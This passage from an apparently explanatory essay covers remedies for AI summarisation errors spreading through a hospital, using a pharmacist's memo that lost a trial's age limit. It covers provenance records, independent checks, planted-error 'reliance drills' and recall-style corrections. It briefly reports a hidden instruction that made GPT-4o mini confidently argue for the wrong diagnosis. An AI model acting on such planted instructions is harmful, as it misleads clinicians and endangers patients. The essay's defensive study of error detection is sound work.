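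Copying the limits themselves would help more. The hospital could require each memo to quote the trial report on who took part, what dose they received, for how long, and what harms occurred. If the AI system dropped the age limit, Ana would have to fill in that line from the report and would see "aged 65 to 75". Asking an AI system for particular facts also seems safer than asking it to be accurate, because requests for accuracy made most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested generalise more.

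The prescribing software could then store the trial's age range and warn the nurse when she enters a 90-year-old patient. A doctor might still have good reasons to treat that patient, since a trial that left out 90-year-olds doesn't show that the drug harms them. With the warning, the doctor would know that the decision rests on something other than the trial. Each memo would take a few extra minutes, and busy staff would get one more alert, which they may learn to dismiss.

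A provenance record adds the claim's history. For this sentence, it would show that the trial report said "outpatients aged 65 to 75", that an AI system changed this to "older outpatients", that Ana copied it without checking the patient groups, and that the committee shortened it to "older patients". A reader could then see where the limit disappeared. The Google researchers suggest cryptographic signatures to show who made each piece of content, with what technology and on whose authority. They also propose standard logs of exchanges between AI systems, and "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of important material that people have checked and protected for reference.

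They concede that provenance shows who produced a claim without showing whether it is true. It also works only if most people adopt it. When only some documents carry records, people can use a missing record to cast doubt on a genuine document. Detailed records could also let an employer monitor its staff. Ana would have to admit that she used AI, and people who admit this tend to be trusted less.

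### Saving careful checks for high stakes

Thorough checks take too long to apply to everything. The committee described earlier had time to check only 20 of its 60 memos properly, and so caught 25% of all errors. If 20 of the memos went into protocols that accounted for 90% of the patients affected, checking those 20 and catching 75% of their errors would prevent about 68% of the harm in the same time, assuming the errors are equally common and equally serious.

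A memo also needs a stricter check before it goes to a larger audience, because the more people each recipient tells, the higher the catch rate needed to stop an error's spread from growing. The check should be independent. A second pharmacist could read the trial report and write down which patients it covered before seeing Ana's memo, so that the phrase "older outpatients" doesn't influence her. She could also sign a note of what she compared, so that colleagues see that checking is normal.

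Predicting which documents will matter is difficult. Nobody would have chosen the 1980 opioid letter for scrutiny. One solution is to check a claim when someone wants to reuse it for a more serious purpose. The committee could require someone to check the trial report before it bases a protocol on a memo. It could also try a new protocol in one clinic before giving it to 40 nurses. That would limit how many patients an error reaches, though one clinic might see no 90-year-olds for months.

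### Reliance drills

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) suggest testing whether people notice AI mistakes by planting some. They compare these reliance drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. Investigators carry out five steps:

1. Choose a mistake that matters but isn't too obvious.
2. Assess what could go wrong if someone acts on it.
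3. Put the mistake into the AI's answer and see whether the user rejects it.
4. Look for any harm the drill caused, including stress and excessive distrust of AI.
5. Help people who missed the mistake, starting with a simple warning.

A hidden instruction can cause an AI to make a mistake. In one example, such an instruction led GPT-4o mini to confidently explain why a heart sound pointed to the wrong disease.

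The paper proposes a trial with at least 150 medical students but does not report running any drills. Some students would work alone, some would have AI help, and some would have AI help with one or two planted errors, followed by feedback. In similar laboratory studies, Vicente and Matute gave people wrong AI labels, but no patients were relying on the volunteers.

In the authors' medical example, about one AI-drafted email in a thousand contains a planted error. A doctor who sends 20 such emails a day would see only four or five planted errors a year, too few to judge that doctor fairly. A hundred doctors would see about 450, enough to estimate their combined catch rate to within about five percentage points. This estimate would be valuable because hardly anyone has measured real catch rates, but it would depend on the planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones.

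A planted error could escape the drill. Suppose a hospital plants errors in 10 of 1,000 trial summaries, Ana misses half of them, and software blocks 99% of the memos that contain them. On average, 0.05 planted errors would escape. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and Ana checks one summary in ten, about 180 of its own errors would escape. The drill would be worth the added risk if it made her even slightly more careful. But software can't stop her from repeating a planted claim to a colleague in conversation, so investigators need to tell her it is false as soon as she accepts it. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills in an emergency. Where any mistake could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, they would allow drills only in training exercises.

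Drills could also backfire if staff switch to chatbots that their employer doesn't monitor. And the drills test only the person using the AI. A hospital could plant an error in a memo to see whether a committee catches it, but the memo would carry a colleague's name, and the members might trust their colleagues less afterwards.

### Corrections that work like product recalls

When a carmaker finds a faulty brake, it can look up which cars have it and write to the registered owners about where to get it replaced. Someone who corrects a memo usually has no list of its readers and no way to identify copies. A hospital could have both if it numbered its memos and asked anyone who reuses one to record the new document in a register.

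In the earlier example, the correction had to pass from person to person, so it reached only 33 of the 84 people who needed it (39%). If the hospital could write to all 84 directly and 70% acted on the notice, the correction would reach about 59. The notice should also include exact instructions, since most of the authors whom Avenell and colleagues alerted to retracted trials were unsure how to proceed. For Ana's memo, the instructions could be to restore the age limit and review every patient over 75 who received the drug.

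Withdrawing a claim is harder than recalling faulty brakes, because people remember claims, reword them and pass them to hospitals that aren't on the register. Even a prompt correction can leave errors in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit in which lawyers admitted that they had used AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. Their corrected version removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Sending too many notices can lead people to ignore them. Haber warns that tracking every small error could overwhelm professionals and put them off useful tools.

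### Haber's five stages

Haber arranges remedies by when they act, borrowing from a guide to handling computer security incidents. He suggests several measures for each stage, including these:

| Stage | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stop AI systems from producing errors | Make them look up trusted sources |
| Containment | Catch errors before anyone acts on them | Make users confirm that they checked an answer before exporting it |
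| Control | Keep errors from becoming official | Train court clerks to recognise typical AI fabrications |
| Mitigation | Correct errors that have shaped decisions | Record known AI errors in legal citation services and medical record systems |
| Resilience | Adapt to new kinds of error | Collect anonymous error reports nationally, as in aviation |

The confirmation box looks like a weak way to contain errors in Ana's case. Haber cites research published by the consulting firm Accenture in which software highlighted possible problems in AI text. Even with the highlights, people found only 54% of the omissions, and investigating inaccuracies made the task take up to 61% longer. Without highlights, people could easily click a confirmation box without checking the text.

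To improve resilience, Haber also suggests protecting professionals from liability for some AI errors if they followed current guidelines. This could encourage people to report mistakes they would otherwise hide. It could also give them less reason to check for more than the guidelines require, so the guidelines would need to cover distortions as well as invented sources.

### What would have saved the age limit

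| Remedy | Effect on Ana's mistake |
|---|---|
| Checking that the trial exists | None, because it does |
| An AI system that searches for sources | Little, because Ana's system was already summarising the right trial |
| A notice saying "written with AI assistance" | Helps only if it prompts someone to open the report |
| A note saying that nobody checked the patient groups | Tells the committee what to check |
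| Quoting the trial's description of its patients | Very likely restores the limit |
| A second pharmacist who reads the report first | Very likely finds the error |
| A reliance drill | Might have taught Ana to check patient groups |
| A trial run in one clinic | Fewer patients at risk, but the error remains |
| A notice to everyone who used the memo | Limits the harm once someone finds the error |

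Quoting the trial's description probably helps the most for the effort, because it takes Ana a few minutes and helps everyone after her in the chain. Finding contrary trials would still take a new literature search, which is reasonable before a hospital gives a drug to hundreds of patients but too slow for every memo.
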